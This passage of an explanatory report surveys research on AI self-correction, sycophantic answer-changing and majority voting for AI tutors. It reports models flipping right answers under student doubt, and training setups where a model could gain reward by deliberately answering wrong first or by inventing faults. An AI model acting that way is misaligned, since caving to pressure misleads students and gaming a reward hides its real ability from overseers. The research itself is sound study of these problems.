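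In another of their experiments, GPT-3.5 answered CommonSenseQA without explaining its reasoning and scored 75.35%. When it then reviewed its answers and gave a verdict before its reasons, accuracy fell to 74.77%. When it gave the reasons first, accuracy rose to 75.92%, the same score it got when asked to reason in its first answer. This suggests that the small gains from review come from reasoning that the first answer skipped. Many current models reason before they reply, so they probably already have this benefit.

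Later tests support the point about wording but not the claim that self-correction works in general. Huang and colleagues had already tried a fairly neutral prompt, asking GPT-4 Turbo at zero temperature to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a loss of one question in 200. Zhang gave 11 open models five differently worded review prompts for the same first answers to BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. All five prompts lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. In a wider comparison of 29 open models on three tasks, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ but only 10 of the 28 on GSM8K.

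Whether self-review helps seems to depend at least as much on the kind of problem as on the prompt. Stav and colleagues also used zero temperature, with newer models, and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled results across models. The gains were largest on logic puzzles that ask for true or false values satisfying a formula, where the model can check its answer by substituting the values into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on these puzzles rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Within one large benchmark, subtasks with more easily checked answers also tended to show larger gains (a rank correlation of 0.65, with checkability rated by two language models).

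Stronger models also changed right answers to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4% after it reviewed its answers. It fixed 10.6% of all answers but broke 9.3%, so more than a quarter of its right answers became wrong. Some of a tutor's answers are easier to check than others. The solution of 3x − 5 = 10 can be tested by substitution, but there is no comparable test for an explanation of why a student found the topic confusing.

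### Noticing an error and correcting it

Self-Refine relies on the model to notice a mistake and then repair it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* measured these abilities separately. Three models attempted 500 of the longer GSM8K problems. For each wrong solution, one prompt asked the model whether it was correct, and another asked the model to check it and fix any errors. In a further test, the model had to name the faulty step and then use that as a hint to correct the solution.

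| Model | Wrong solutions | Noticed | Corrected | Corrected with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku was poor at screening its own answers, detecting only 15 of its errors (a recall of 10%), but it corrected 43 when told to rework its drafts. For at least 28 of those corrections, it had approved the original wrong answer when asked for a verdict, so it must have solved the problem again without first recognising a mistake. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite pattern, detecting most of its errors but failing to fix most of those it detected.

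The experiment included only wrong solutions, so the high detection figure is hard to interpret. A model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. Without a false alarm rate, it is unclear whether GPT-3.5 Turbo could distinguish wrong solutions from right ones or simply called most solutions wrong. Up to three rounds of checking and solving again corrected 67.9% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors and 60.8% of Claude 3 Haiku's, but the experiment could not show how often those rounds would change right answers to wrong ones.

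According to the abstract, hints about an error's location hurt all three models. But DeepSeek-Chat corrected eight of its 30 errors with a hint and five without, although these numbers are too small to show that hints helped. The hints clearly hurt the other two models. The models generated the hints themselves, so a wrong hint probably led a model to change the wrong line.

### What happens over repeated rounds

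Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, included right answers and tracked what happened to them. They tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families, on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Each model wrote its solution in separate steps and then judged whether it was correct. If the model judged the solution wrong, it named the first faulty step. The software then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

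Having models go back to an earlier step and restart from there brought gains of 20 to 40 percentage points when an answer key was used to choose which solutions to correct. Dividing the reasoning into separate steps helped the models find the fault. They went back far enough to remove the first error, as identified by the consensus of three stronger models, in 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% for ordinary continuous reasoning. Restarts free of errors were two to four times as likely to lead to a correct answer as those that kept an error.

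When the models judged their own solutions, the loop did more harm than good. It made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. At those rates, only a model that started below about 36% accuracy would gain. In later rounds, the models flagged wrong answers more reliably but recognised right ones less often. Selection probably explains part of this, since a problem reaches a third round only if the model has already rejected its answer twice. Whatever the cause, a right answer that the model keeps rejecting will eventually be replaced by a wrong one.

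Asking the model nine times instead of once only shifted the balance between catching wrong answers and flagging right ones. When at least one complaint out of nine triggered a revision, the check caught 94.6% of wrong answers but also flagged 69.1% of right ones. When all nine had to agree, it flagged 5.4% of right answers but caught only 34.7% of wrong ones. Under both rules, the share of right answers the loop broke was still larger than the share of wrong answers it fixed.

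How the loop ended turned out to be more informative:

| How the loop ended | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model approved its solution | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| The model rejected the solution but found no faulty step | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| The rounds ran out | 77.4% | 5.4% |

Samanta and colleagues therefore kept the revised answer only if the model had approved it, and otherwise went back to the first answer. With this rule, the loop produced a net gain in nearly every round and beat Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification on every model except the smallest. A tutor could adopt the rule without extra computation. It could also pass unresolved reviews to a person, since the model was unable to settle them.

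Another safeguard is to choose in advance which answers to revise. Zhang trained small classifiers to do this using features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. On a causal reasoning task, though, the classifier for Qwen3-Coder-30B blocked every useful change. Accuracy stayed at 56.1%, whereas revising everything would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory. To train such a classifier, a school would need a set of marked answers from its own subject.

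None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku are years old, and the models that Samanta and colleagues tested were weaker than the best commercial ones even when new, so the exact rates will not carry over to current models. On the truss problems described earlier, for example, current models found at least 90% of planted errors, although those errors were in a student's work and not their own. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model in any of these self-review tests, gained three points on logic puzzles and one to one and a half on general reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a smaller model that reasons at length before answering, corrected 27 wrong GSM8K answers but changed 31 correct ones to wrong, though about half of its reasoning ran into a length limit. For models that already check their work as they reason, one more self-review will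 most likely change accuracy only slightly, in either direction.

### When the student asks "are you sure?"

Students can also start this process themselves by questioning the tutor's answer. The model must then either keep the answer or change it. The student's doubt works like a critique prompt, but it comes from someone the model has been trained to please.

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, called this the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini Pro, answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 percentage points of accuracy. The wording of the challenge mattered a great deal:

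| Challenge | Answers changed | Accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | −8.1 |
| The user claims a PhD and disagrees | 47.0% | −17.9 |
| "My teacher told me this answer is wrong. Are you sure?" | 54.4% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | −22.9 |

All ten models changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, so they had some ability to distinguish the two. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points because 88% of its initial answers were right. The simulated user challenged every answer, so its challenges gave no information about which ones were wrong. Real students may doubt wrong answers more often than right ones, so their challenges may lower accuracy less.

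*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used eleven challenges, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that the textbook disagrees, and found that the model gave in more often to more aggressive ones. *Not One Belief* (2026), which studied short factual answers, found that challenges containing no new information turned right answers into wrong ones but did not correct answers that were already wrong. Asking the question again did not correct them either.

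*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for longer replies. An empty challenge can prompt real correction if the model has room to reason before committing to an answer, and how often it corrects itself rather than caving in depends on how long a reply the experimenters allow. The two findings are compatible, because a model can rework an algebra problem and discover a slip but has little to rework when the question asks for a date or a name. A tutor should therefore solve the problem again before replying to a doubtful student, and software that limits replies to a sentence or two may be encouraging the model to give in.

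The size of these effects is hard to measure. A model may change some answers whenever it sees a question twice, and researchers have to measure that rate before they can attribute the remaining changes to pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that at least one recent challenge experiment had no such control. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that changes in formatting alone can shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The best current models appear much steadier. In the truss test, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon nearly always stood by correct work that the student doubted.

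### Self-review in tutoring

Few studies directly test self-review on tutor messages. *Molly* (2024) describes a Python programming tutor that reviews each answer for sensible content, correct code and usefulness to the learner, then repeatedly refines it. The tutor refines its answers using others retrieved from a knowledge base, so the check is partly external, and any improvement could come from the retrieved material.

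The Munich statistics course might have supplied a cleaner test. The study of the first mock exam, by Herklotz and colleagues, measured errors in feedback that nobody had reviewed. A companion study then compared ways of improving the feedback. Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, took 179 student answers from the following year's exam and compared the platform's original GPT-4 feedback with four alternatives:

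- GPT-4o with the original prompt
- GPT-4o with a new prompt that described good feedback and asked for step-by-step reasoning
- the same new prompt with one example of good feedback
- a version of GPT-4o with further training on feedback that the researchers had labelled by type, using the prompt with the example

None of these is a review loop, because the model never reconsiders a finished draft. Step-by-step reasoning comes before the feedback, within a single reply. Ippisch and colleagues recorded which kinds of comment the feedback contained, such as an explanation of why the answer was wrong or advice on how students could check their own understanding, but they did not score whether the feedback was true.

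The new prompt made the greatest difference on that measure. Advice on self-checking appeared in 33% of the original messages, in none of GPT-4o's messages with the old prompt and in 77.8% of them with the new one. A limit of 300 tokens had cut some of GPT-4o's messages short, but the advice was missing from the complete ones too. Adding an example lowered the figure to 33.1%, and further training brought it to 43.2%. As with the word-inclusion task, a clear first instruction achieved what a developer might otherwise have tried to add through revision. The new prompt cost €0.53 for all 179 messages, compared with €14.56 for the version with further training. At the new prompt's price, testing a loop with three calls per message would have cost perhaps €2.

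## Training models to check themselves

Prompted self-review often fails because models judge their own answers badly, but developers can train that judgement directly. The argument for doing so is that checking an answer is easier than producing one, which is truer of some school subjects than others.

### Why checking can be easier than answering

The **generation-verification gap** is the difference between how reliably a model judges proposed answers and how reliably it produces correct ones. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates the gap in computation from the gap in factual knowledge because the two have different causes.

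In computation, a model can check an answer using only the information in the problem, and the check can be shorter than the solution. Finding a number that satisfies x³ + 2x = 33 takes some searching, but confirming x = 3 takes one line, 27 + 6 = 33. A model can also recompute a result by another route. If it has written 17 × 24 = 398, it can add 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, get 408 and find the error.

A model can check a fact, such as a date or a name, only against what it retained from training. It may still recognise an answer that it can't recall, much as a person who has forgotten a name can pick it out of a list. To study this, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of them. With too little exposure to a fact, the models could neither judge whether statements of it were true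 nor produce it. With more exposure, they learned to judge the statements before they could produce the fact.

The same pattern appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 when the researchers asked about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. The models never became reliable at both tasks for lottery numbers, which few texts repeat and which a model can't work out if it never learned them. More reasoning effort made little difference to recall or overall checking accuracy.

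Facts that change cause a further problem. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an answer in the training text, the models began to produce the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A tutor checking a draft about who holds a public office might therefore approve the name of a former officeholder.

Long arguments can also be hard to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained only to reach correct final answers often approve proofs with obvious logical flaws. An explanation of a student's misconception is probably more like a proof than a sum in how hard it is to check.

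A model may fail to correct an error in its own text even when it has the knowledge to do so. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply. Fourteen open models without built-in reasoning recovered from the error 64.5% less often, on average, when it was in their own reply. Tsui traced this to training conversations, which almost never show writers correcting their own mistakes. Further training of Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced the difference by 76%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% across the models.

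Those errors were planted, however. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and attributed them to a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the rest.

### Rewarding a better second answer

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to teach Google's Gemini models to improve an answer on a second attempt. They called their method SCoRe.

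The researchers first tried a simpler approach, training the model to imitate examples in which a right answer follows a wrong one. The model learned to leave most of its answers unchanged. It was also poor at correcting its new mistakes, because the examples contained the mistakes of an earlier version of the model.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result. The model answered a problem, was told there might be an error, and answered again. A program compared the second answer with the key and gave a reward if it was right. Both answers improved, but the second increasingly repeated the first. The reward did not favour correction, because the model received the same reward for giving its best answer first and repeating it as for correcting a mistake.

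SCoRe avoids this in two stages:

1. **Hold the first answer still.** The reward depends only on the second answer, and a penalty keeps the model's first answers close to those of the original model. The model can then earn more only by revising better.
2. **Reward progress.** Both answers now earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of α × (second reward − first reward), where α is a constant that should ideally exceed 1.

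With α = 2 as an illustration, the totals are:

| First answer | Second answer | Total without bonus | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The bonus lowers the reward for changing a right answer to a wrong one. But it also rewards correcting a wrong answer more than being right both times, so on its own it could encourage the model to get the first answer wrong on purpose. To prevent this, the second stage penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model. The penalty seems to have worked. First-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on competition mathematics and fell only from 53.7% to 52.4% on programming problems, a difference of two problems.

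Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash was 11.2 points less accurate in mathematics on its second attempt than on its first. After training, its accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. In programming, the trained Gemini 1.0 Pro improved from 52.4% to 64.6%. The 4.4-point gain in mathematics fell to 2.2 points without the first stage of training and to 2.6 points without the bonus used in the second.

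The trained model corrected 14.5% of its wrong mathematics answers and changed about 2.3% of its right ones to wrong ones. At those rates, a second attempt raises accuracy only for models that start below about 86%, and many tutors already do better than that on school mathematics.

### Rewarding an accurate verdict

A developer can also train the check without training the revision. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, did this with three small Qwen2.5 models and a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each training step went as follows:

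1. **Sample.** The current model writes eight answers to each problem in a batch.
2. **Label.** A program compares each answer with the key and marks it right or wrong.
3. **Select.** The software discards malformed and overlong answers, along with problems that the model never solved. From the rest it picks equal numbers of right and wrong answers, spread over many problems.
4. **Judge.** The model sees a problem with one of its answers and decides whether the answer is correct.
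5. **Reward.** A verdict that matches the label earns a reward, and the update favours verdicts that score above the average for the same answer.

With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a model cannot earn a high reward by approving everything, as it could if most answers were right. The method also avoids both problems that SCoRe had to solve. There is no second answer to copy, and since the reward applies only to the verdict, the model gains nothing by writing answers that are easy to reject.

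Chen and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, which rewards right answers, and with a schedule that alternated between the two. They averaged the share of problems solved over six mathematics benchmarks, and tested the verdicts on solutions by another model:

| Model size | Solved: answer training | Solved: verdict training | Solved: alternating | Verdicts right: before training | Verdicts right: answer training | Verdicts right: verdict training |
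|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to produce them, but used fewer tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens. The researchers attribute the reduction to well-timed checks that replace many pointless ones.

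They also conclude that training a model to answer questions does not teach it to check answers. Their results support this for the two smaller models, but answer training raised the largest model's verdict accuracy almost as much as verdict training did. Even the best of these models gave a wrong verdict on three solutions in ten, which is too many for a tutor that uses the verdicts to decide which answers students see. The experiments covered only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

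*DeepSeekMath-V2* trains a model at large scale to write a proof and then assess it, giving it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A separately trained verifier scores the proof, and the reward gives 76% of the weight to the quality of the proof and 24% to the quality of the assessment. A complete proof with an accurate assessment therefore earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model admits the flaws and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. Admitting flaws raises the reward, but a correct proof always earns more, so writing a bad proof on purpose is a poor strategy.

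Shao and colleagues found another loophole, in which a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing faults. They trained a second checker to test whether the faults were real, and the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by this checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. A tutor would need a similar check, since an invented fault can lead it to change a correct line when it revises.

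After this training, repeated self-checking did improve proofs on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. In its most intensive setting, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. That setting started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each proof, which is more than a tutor could do while a student waits for a hint.

Most of these methods need problems with known answers, at least at first. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its training method, and adds that a trained model sometimes tries to correct valid steps.

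### What a model's confidence predicts

If a model's confidence showed which answers it could repair, a tutor could revise only those. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this on 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, answered each question and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer again, judged whether the answer was correct and gave a second one.

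Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model rejected only 32% of its wrong answers (its error recall) and 2% of its right ones (its false alarm rate). It was much better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied, which is another reason to measure a check on the tutor's own mistakes.

The researchers then looked for signals that distinguished the errors the model caught from those it missed. They scored each signal by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen caught error above a randomly chosen missed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

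| Signal | Will the model catch its error? | Will a changed answer be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.48 | – |
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Probe of internal activations | at least 0.89 | 0.61 |

Token probabilities did not help predict whether the model would detect an error, probably because it had already chosen the answer with the highest probability. The model's stated confidence predicted detection fairly well. The best predictor was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the network just after the answer, before the model is told to check it.

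None of the outward signals predicted whether a correction would succeed. The model changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right, whether or not it had identified the original error. Low confidence indicates that an answer is uncertain, but not that the model can produce a better one. The probe was slightly better than chance, and did much better on wrong answers that the researchers had supplied (0.81 to 0.86).

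A tutor could therefore send a factual draft to a person or an external check when the model's stated confidence is low, but the model may not be able to fix the draft itself. The probe is less practical because it requires access to the network's internal numbers, which commercial services don't usually provide.

### Checks inside the reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply. Developers train them with rewards for correct final answers, and their reasoning comes to include phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". A model may reach an answer, substitute it into the equation and try another method before replying, so part of the review loop happens before the model writes a draft.

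In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this checking achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and marked each point where a model reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the later reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

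*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the same for checks of intermediate steps, about 85% to 95% of which only confirmed the earlier result. Both studies also found that models reflected more on easier problems, where there was less to correct.

Reflection is less wasteful than these percentages make it look. If most first answers are right, most checks should confirm them, and a model that gives the same answer five times adds four confirmations to the count. When Kang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B stop at its first answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. That is a quarter more wrong answers, which is a serious drawback if students will read them.

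Training on reasoning helps mainly by improving the first answer. Models trained on examples with six candidate answers scored about four points higher than those trained on examples with one, and nearly all of that gain was already present in the first answer. More examples of successful corrections did not make the models better at correcting themselves.

### What another review adds

If a model has already checked its work, a separate self-review has less left to find. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much accuracy would rise if a model kept generating answers until a checker approved one. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models gained very little from checking their own answers, and more when the checker came from a different model family. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared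 with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to essays, law and other open-ended work. The researchers gave 34 models 1,000 difficult problems, each with a checklist of about ten requirements, and let them revise their answers over five turns. Without feedback, the commercial reasoning models' scores changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. When the researchers told the models which requirements they had missed, most of the large models scored above 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%.

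Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the feedback came from the same checklist as the score. But the models could make the changes once they knew what was missing, so their difficulty was in finding the faults, and telling a reasoning model to look again does not help it find them.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently through repeated refinement, with smaller gains in later rounds. But in *RefineBench*, the same model lost 0.1 points. The two benchmarks use different tasks, and the newest models in *RefineBench* date from mid-2025.

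None of these studies tested tutoring. They scored solutions, proofs, facts and essays, but not whether a model judged a student's work fairly or gave a suitable hint. Skill at those tasks may not carry over to tutoring, as the truss test showed. A developer whose tutor already runs on a reasoning model should therefore compare its messages with and without an extra review, on real student work that includes plenty of correct answers, before paying for the review.

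## Sampling several answers and keeping the most common

Software can also check a tutor's answer without asking for a critique. It has the model solve the same problem several times from scratch and keeps the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, named this method self-consistency. In a tutor it would work like this:

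1. **Sample.** The model writes several solutions at a temperature above zero, so that its reasoning varies. No solution is in the prompt for another.
2. **Extract.** A program reads the final answer from each solution.
3. **Group.** Solutions with the same final answer go together, whatever their reasoning.
4. **Keep.** The tutor sends an explanation from the largest group.

The method relies on correct solutions agreeing more often than incorrect ones. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. When Google's PaLM always chose the most probable token, it subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, by different steps. With 40 samples per problem, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest starting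 with five or ten samples, which bring most of the gain.

### Ten solutions per problem in algebra and statistics

The best-known test in tutoring comes from *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024). They used the "Dec 15 Version" of ChatGPT 3.5 and one topic from each of four OpenStax textbooks. They gave ChatGPT only the text of each problem, and it returned a worked solution that could serve as a hint.

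Six undergraduates checked whether each solution had the right answer, correct steps and no inappropriate language. Bhandari then generated ten solutions per problem, and the same students checked those and grouped them by answer. If the largest group had a wrong answer, the problem counted as an error. A random draw settled ties.

| Textbook | Problems | Errors with one solution | Errors after voting |
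|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary Algebra | 24 | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate Algebra | 15 | 47% | 2% |
| College Algebra | 11 | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 24 | 29% | 13% |

These are small samples. The 2% figures amount to less than one problem because they average the six students' judgements. In statistics, voting reduced the errors from seven problems to about three. The topics may also have suited ChatGPT, since the researchers would have replaced any topic with fewer than eight usable hints. Even so, voting had a large effect in algebra, where it removed nearly all of the 16 errors.

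Pardos and Bhandari also ran a learning experiment, but it used hints approved by a person instead of hints chosen by voting. ChatGPT wrote one solution per problem, Bhandari checked it by hand, and the experiment excluded any problem whose solution failed the check.

The 274 participants, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, took a three-question test, practised on five problems and took the same test again. Scores rose by 17.0 percentage points with ChatGPT's hints, 11.6 with hints by human tutors and 1.9 with no hints. Only the ChatGPT group did significantly better than the group without hints, and the difference between the ChatGPT and human-tutor groups was not significant. The ChatGPT group also had more room to improve because it started at 43.5%, while the others started at 53.5% and 55.2%. KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math* questions whether the result would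 carry over to real students, since 120 of the 394 people recruited did not finish even though they were paid.

### Scattered mistakes and shared mistakes

Voting can find the right answer even when most of the samples are wrong. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a problem are right. If the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each of those gets about 10% of the votes and the right answer usually wins. If the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, that answer usually wins, and more samples only make this more certain. The table gives the chance that the vote is right, with ties broken at random:

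| Samples | Six different wrong answers | One shared wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 76% | 27% |
| 40 | 99% | 10% |

This may be why voting helped less in statistics. The topic was independent and mutually exclusive events, which are easy to confuse. If two events with nonzero probabilities are mutually exclusive, they cannot be independent, because when one happens the other can't. A model that treats the terms as synonyms will make the same mistake in sample after sample. A yes/no question also has only one wrong answer, so all wrong answers match, whereas a slip in algebra can produce almost any number. Herklotz and colleagues found a similar conceptual error in the Munich feedback, which repeatedly confused ordinal variables with other types. But Pardos and Bhandari did not report how the wrong answers were distributed, and with only about three problems left, the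 difference could also be partly chance.

As models improve, mistakes that they repeat across samples are likely to make up more of their errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked nine Qwen and Llama models trivia and science questions, and counted an error as self-consistent if the model repeated it in all 15 further samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

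When questions are hard, voting can make a right answer less likely on most of them. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting reduced the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, compared with a single sample. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 percentage points. These small models did only a little better than guessing among the options, so the result is weak evidence of how voting would affect a capable model on school algebra.

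Software could also send an explanation only if most samples agree. Wang and colleagues found that agreement correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and proposed using it to measure the model's uncertainty. But this check would still let through mistakes that most samples share. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly by changing the wording, language or order of options rather than resampling the same question. About 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

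By their counts, a gate at that threshold would catch 40% of the wrong answers and flag about 7% of the correct ones. Students would see 89.7% of all answers, and 94.2% of those would be correct, up from 91.3% without the gate. That is a useful improvement, but most of the errors would still reach students.

Adding votes from a different model might correct some of the mistakes that one model's answers share, though the evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. In the finance test, however, the two models shared consistent errors about 3.5 times as often as expected by chance. The finance questions came largely from multiple-choice exams, where models have fewer wrong answers to choose from.

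### Messages without a final answer

Voting works only if a program can compare the answers. Even in algebra, the program must treat √4 and 2 as the same answer. A hint, a question to the student or a comment on an essay has no final answer to count. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a 2025 trial in UK classrooms, human tutors found factual errors in only five of 3,617 drafts by Google's LearnLM. One of those drafts asked the student for three numbers when it should have asked for two, a mistake that solving the problem ten times might not have exposed.

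Researchers have tried several substitutes for counting answers. *PromptHive* (2024) describes a follow-up that used one of them, on the same platform as Pardos and Bhandari. A model wrote 30 versions of the hints for each of 80 college algebra questions. Software turned each version into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept the version closest to the average. Learners gained 8.1 percentage points with these hints and 7.5 with human-written ones, which was not a significant difference. This shows that the selected hints were useful, but not that the selection removed errors, since the most typical version may contain the most common mistake.

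*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes a system in which two copies of OpenAI's o3-mini each write feedback on a mathematical proof and a third copy chooses the better version. This method works for any kind of text, but it relies on the model's judgement, which voting was meant to avoid.

Voting can also apply to parts of a message. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) proposes sampling several corrections of a student's text and keeping only the edits that recur. A missing article has few possible corrections, so the same edit should appear often, while optional style changes should vary. A writing tutor could use this method to avoid marking acceptable sentences as wrong.

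Numerical marks are easier to combine. *GradeLegal* (2026), a test of 27 models on German law exams, found that groups of models were more robust graders than their individual members. Taking the median mark tended to work best for the stronger groups. A median reduces the influence of one unusually harsh or lenient grader, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that most graders share.

Even when voting finds the right answer, the explanation may be wrong. Wang and colleagues give an example in which PaLM correctly answered that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but supported this with inaccurate population figures. This problem did not arise in Pardos and Bhandari's single solutions, where every hint that failed had both a wrong answer and wrong steps, but Gupta and colleagues found right answers after faulty steps in their algebra dialogues. A tutor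 that votes on answers therefore also needs some way to check the explanation it sends.

Ten samples also take about ten times as much computation to generate as one, although the software can run them at the same time to limit the delay. This matters less for a fixed set of problems, because the tutor can run the vote once for each problem, store the explanation and reuse it. Each reply to a student's own working needs a new set of samples.

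### Voting, critique and debate at equal cost

Extra calls to a model might improve its answers whatever the method, so a fair comparison gives each method the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues compared voting this way with **multi-agent debate**, in which several copies of a model answer a problem, read one another's answers and then answer again. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the full GSM8K test, where a single response was right 76.7% of the time.

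| Responses per problem | Voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

Voting became more accurate with more responses, while a second round of debate brought no improvement. Self-review did worse than either method. One round of self-review takes three calls, and in the experiment described earlier it slightly lowered the accuracy of a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same test. Voting with three calls raised accuracy by almost six percentage points.

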